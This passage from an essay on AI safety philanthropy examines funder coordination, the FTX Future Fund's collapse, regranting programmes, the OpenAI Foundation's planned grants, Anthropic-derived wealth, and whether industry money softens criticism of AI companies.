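Lewars accepts that the harmful projects are a serious objection, especially in AI safety. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks they could share information before acting. The last row of the table supports him, because five funders who require a second opinion make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one funder does. But the calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, which may not be true if all five hire from the same small group of grantmakers.

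Waiting for a second opinion can also lead to a stalemate, as when Austin Chen's two funders each asked why the other wasn't paying. Suppose a project costs $600,000 and is worth $1 million to each of two funders. Either would gain $400,000 by paying alone, but $1 million if only the other paid. If neither knows what the other will do, paying and waiting have the same expected gain for each funder when the other has a 40 per cent chance of paying. If both have that chance of paying, there is a 36 per cent chance that neither pays and a 16 per cent chance that both do, giving the project twice the money it needs.

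The funders can avoid both results by talking to each other. One could promise $300,000 if the other promises the same amount within two weeks. Each would then gain $700,000, and the founder would not need to relay messages between them.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is an example of many projects relying on one donor's fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the fund, which opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, partly for AI safety. By the end of June it had approved about $132 million in grants and investments.

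In November customers tried to withdraw their money from FTX, which didn't have enough to pay them. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Researchers who had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised a grant lost that income.

Some organisations also had to worry about returning money they had already received, even if they had spent it on salaries. American bankruptcy law can allow those winding up a failed company to recover certain payments it made before the bankruptcy, to repay its creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX's charitable operations in 2022.

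Open Philanthropy replaced some of the lost grants, including the money for the Inverse Scaling Prize. No funder today is large enough to do the same if Coefficient's grants were lost. If Coefficient had given half as much in 2025, the field would have lost $200 million, which is more than the total of about $154 million given by all the other funders in Manifund's July directory. Coefficient's money is less precarious than FTX's was because its main donors don't depend on a cryptocurrency exchange, but they could still change their minds or lose much of their fortune.

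### Spreading the decisions

Regranting gives several people separate budgets, so an applicant needs to convince only one of them. By June 2022, the Future Fund's regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, while its staff had made 25 grants and investments worth about $73 million. The regrantors could find projects the staff would have missed, but they all depended on the same donor and lost their budgets when he lost his fortune.

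Manifund now runs the best-known regranting programme. For example, four of its regrantors gave Timaeus the $143,000 it started with, and Coefficient later gave it far more. Manifund's $6 million in 2025 was only about 1 per cent of the total in its directory. Its regrantors can help a researcher begin, but most projects that grow will eventually need a larger funder.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its decisions among several recommenders. In its S-process, they estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and software turns their estimates into proposed grants. The process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender strongly supports over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, plans to use the same process four times a year with about $20 million. Its first donors include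 Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Another way to spread decisions is to bring more donors to an existing grantmaker. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This makes Coefficient less dependent on one family, but if those donors follow its advice, its staff will influence more of the field.

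### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is one of the few organisations that could become as large a funder as Coefficient. It began with OpenAI shares worth roughly $130 billion, but until recently it gave away very little. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 shows that the nonprofit paid about $7.6 million in grants that year and $2.6 million in 2023. At the end of 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 community groups (Bloomberg, *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). The money was for services such as job training and mental health support for veterans. Manifund's directory lists no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025.

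The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* divides the spending among disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience is the foundation's name for helping society cope with the risks of AI. It includes protection against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, research on children's use of AI, and AI model safety, which covers independent testing, industry standards and alignment research.

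| Programme announced in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| First grants for disease research, including Alzheimer's | $100 million |
| Public datasets for health research | more than $125 million |
| AI resilience, all areas | more than $130 million |
| Community services, arts and local journalism | $50 million |

The resilience figure comes from Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Zaremba wrote that the foundation was still finalising the grants, and did not give the share for model safety. If the four resilience areas received equal amounts, model safety would get about $32 million, or 8 per cent of the total in the table, but it might get much more or much less. The health datasets alone, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe in *Public Data for Health*, would cost almost four times as much as that $32 million. The community money went to 163 organisations, according to the OpenAI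 Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation has no legal duty to spend faster. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still counts as a public charity, which exempts it from the 5 per cent payout rule for private foundations. Under that rule it would have to spend about $6.5 billion a year, rather than the planned $1 billion. It has promised a combined $25 billion for disease research and AI resilience, but with no firm deadline.

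The foundation's leaders also have close ties to OpenAI and to existing philanthropy. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, runs the resilience programme, and Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to run the disease programme. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026. He knows alignment research well and has paid for some of it himself, which may help the foundation choose technical projects. It's less clear who at the foundation would champion a group that wanted to restrict OpenAI.

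The foundation affects AI safety through its control of OpenAI as well as through its grants. Delaying one dangerous model could matter more than a year of grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Fortune (2026) that people should also ask whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended.

### Donors enriched by Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon have more to give, but little is known about which AI safety projects they will support. KSL reports that charities hope to receive money for causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work has influenced many technology donors, sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty.

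Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, or $37 billion, 2 per cent of that annual giving would be $740 million, more than all the AI safety giving Manifund counted for 2025.

Existing grantmakers can't expand that quickly. Lewars notes that Coefficient and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, together directed a little over $1.4 billion in 2025, and he doubts that a large organisation can more than double its giving in a year. Doubling would bring them to about $2.8 billion. Donors may therefore hold money for years, or give it to the few organisations that can absorb $50 million at once. Small projects on unusual topics could still have trouble raising $50,000.

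The new money would also rise and fall with AI companies' share prices. If half of AI safety's donations came from AI shares and those shares lost half their value, the field would lose a quarter of its budget. TNW points out that money for scrutinising AI could shrink just when the need for scrutiny grew. A serious accident might cause both. Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares early and keeping several years of grants in cash.

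### Whether companies' money discourages criticism

An organisation funded by a frontier company may soften its criticism to keep the money. Suppose a policy group gets $2 million of its $5 million budget from one developer and thinks a harsh report would carry a 20 per cent chance of losing that funding. The report's expected cost to the group is $400,000. The company doesn't have to threaten the group, which may avoid the subject without discussing why. A less risky topic, such as teaching officials how language models work, will seem like a better use of its time.

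Medical research offers good evidence of a link between who funds a study and what it concludes. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found that studies sponsored by the makers of drugs and devices were 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Part of the difference may be because companies sponsored trials of products that were more likely to work. There is no comparable figure for AI safety, where funders are harder to separate from the industry.

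For example, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI models, and Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. A funder's interests could encourage criticism of one company and discourage criticism of another. Berger told the news site Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and nothing suggests that its funders' interests affected Redwood's findings.

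The prospect of donations hasn't stopped everyone from criticising Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. But its open critics may be people who expect no money from it, while a charity that has applied for $5 million from an Anthropic founder has more reason to keep quiet.

Defenders of company money reply that independent judges can protect researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed $5 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI, and the Simons Foundation, a funder of science, will choose the recipients, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*. OpenAI has also promised $2 million for research on AI and children, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the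 research teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. If such rules cut the policy group's chance of losing its money from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, its harsh report would cost it only $40,000 on average.

Independent judges can't completely protect researchers from a company's influence, because the company still chooses the subject and decides whether to pay again. A mathematics workshop is unlikely to threaten a company's profits. A harder test of researchers' independence would be a grant from OpenAI to study whether it should delay its next model, with the results published on a date the company couldn't change.

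A company that gives an independent fund $5 million a year can stop paying after an unwelcome report, even if it had no say in who received the money. If it instead irrevocably gives the fund $50 million at the start, to spend over ten years, it cannot withhold later payments as punishment. The fund's managers might still hope for another $50 million at the end, so the deed that creates the fund could forbid them to accept it.
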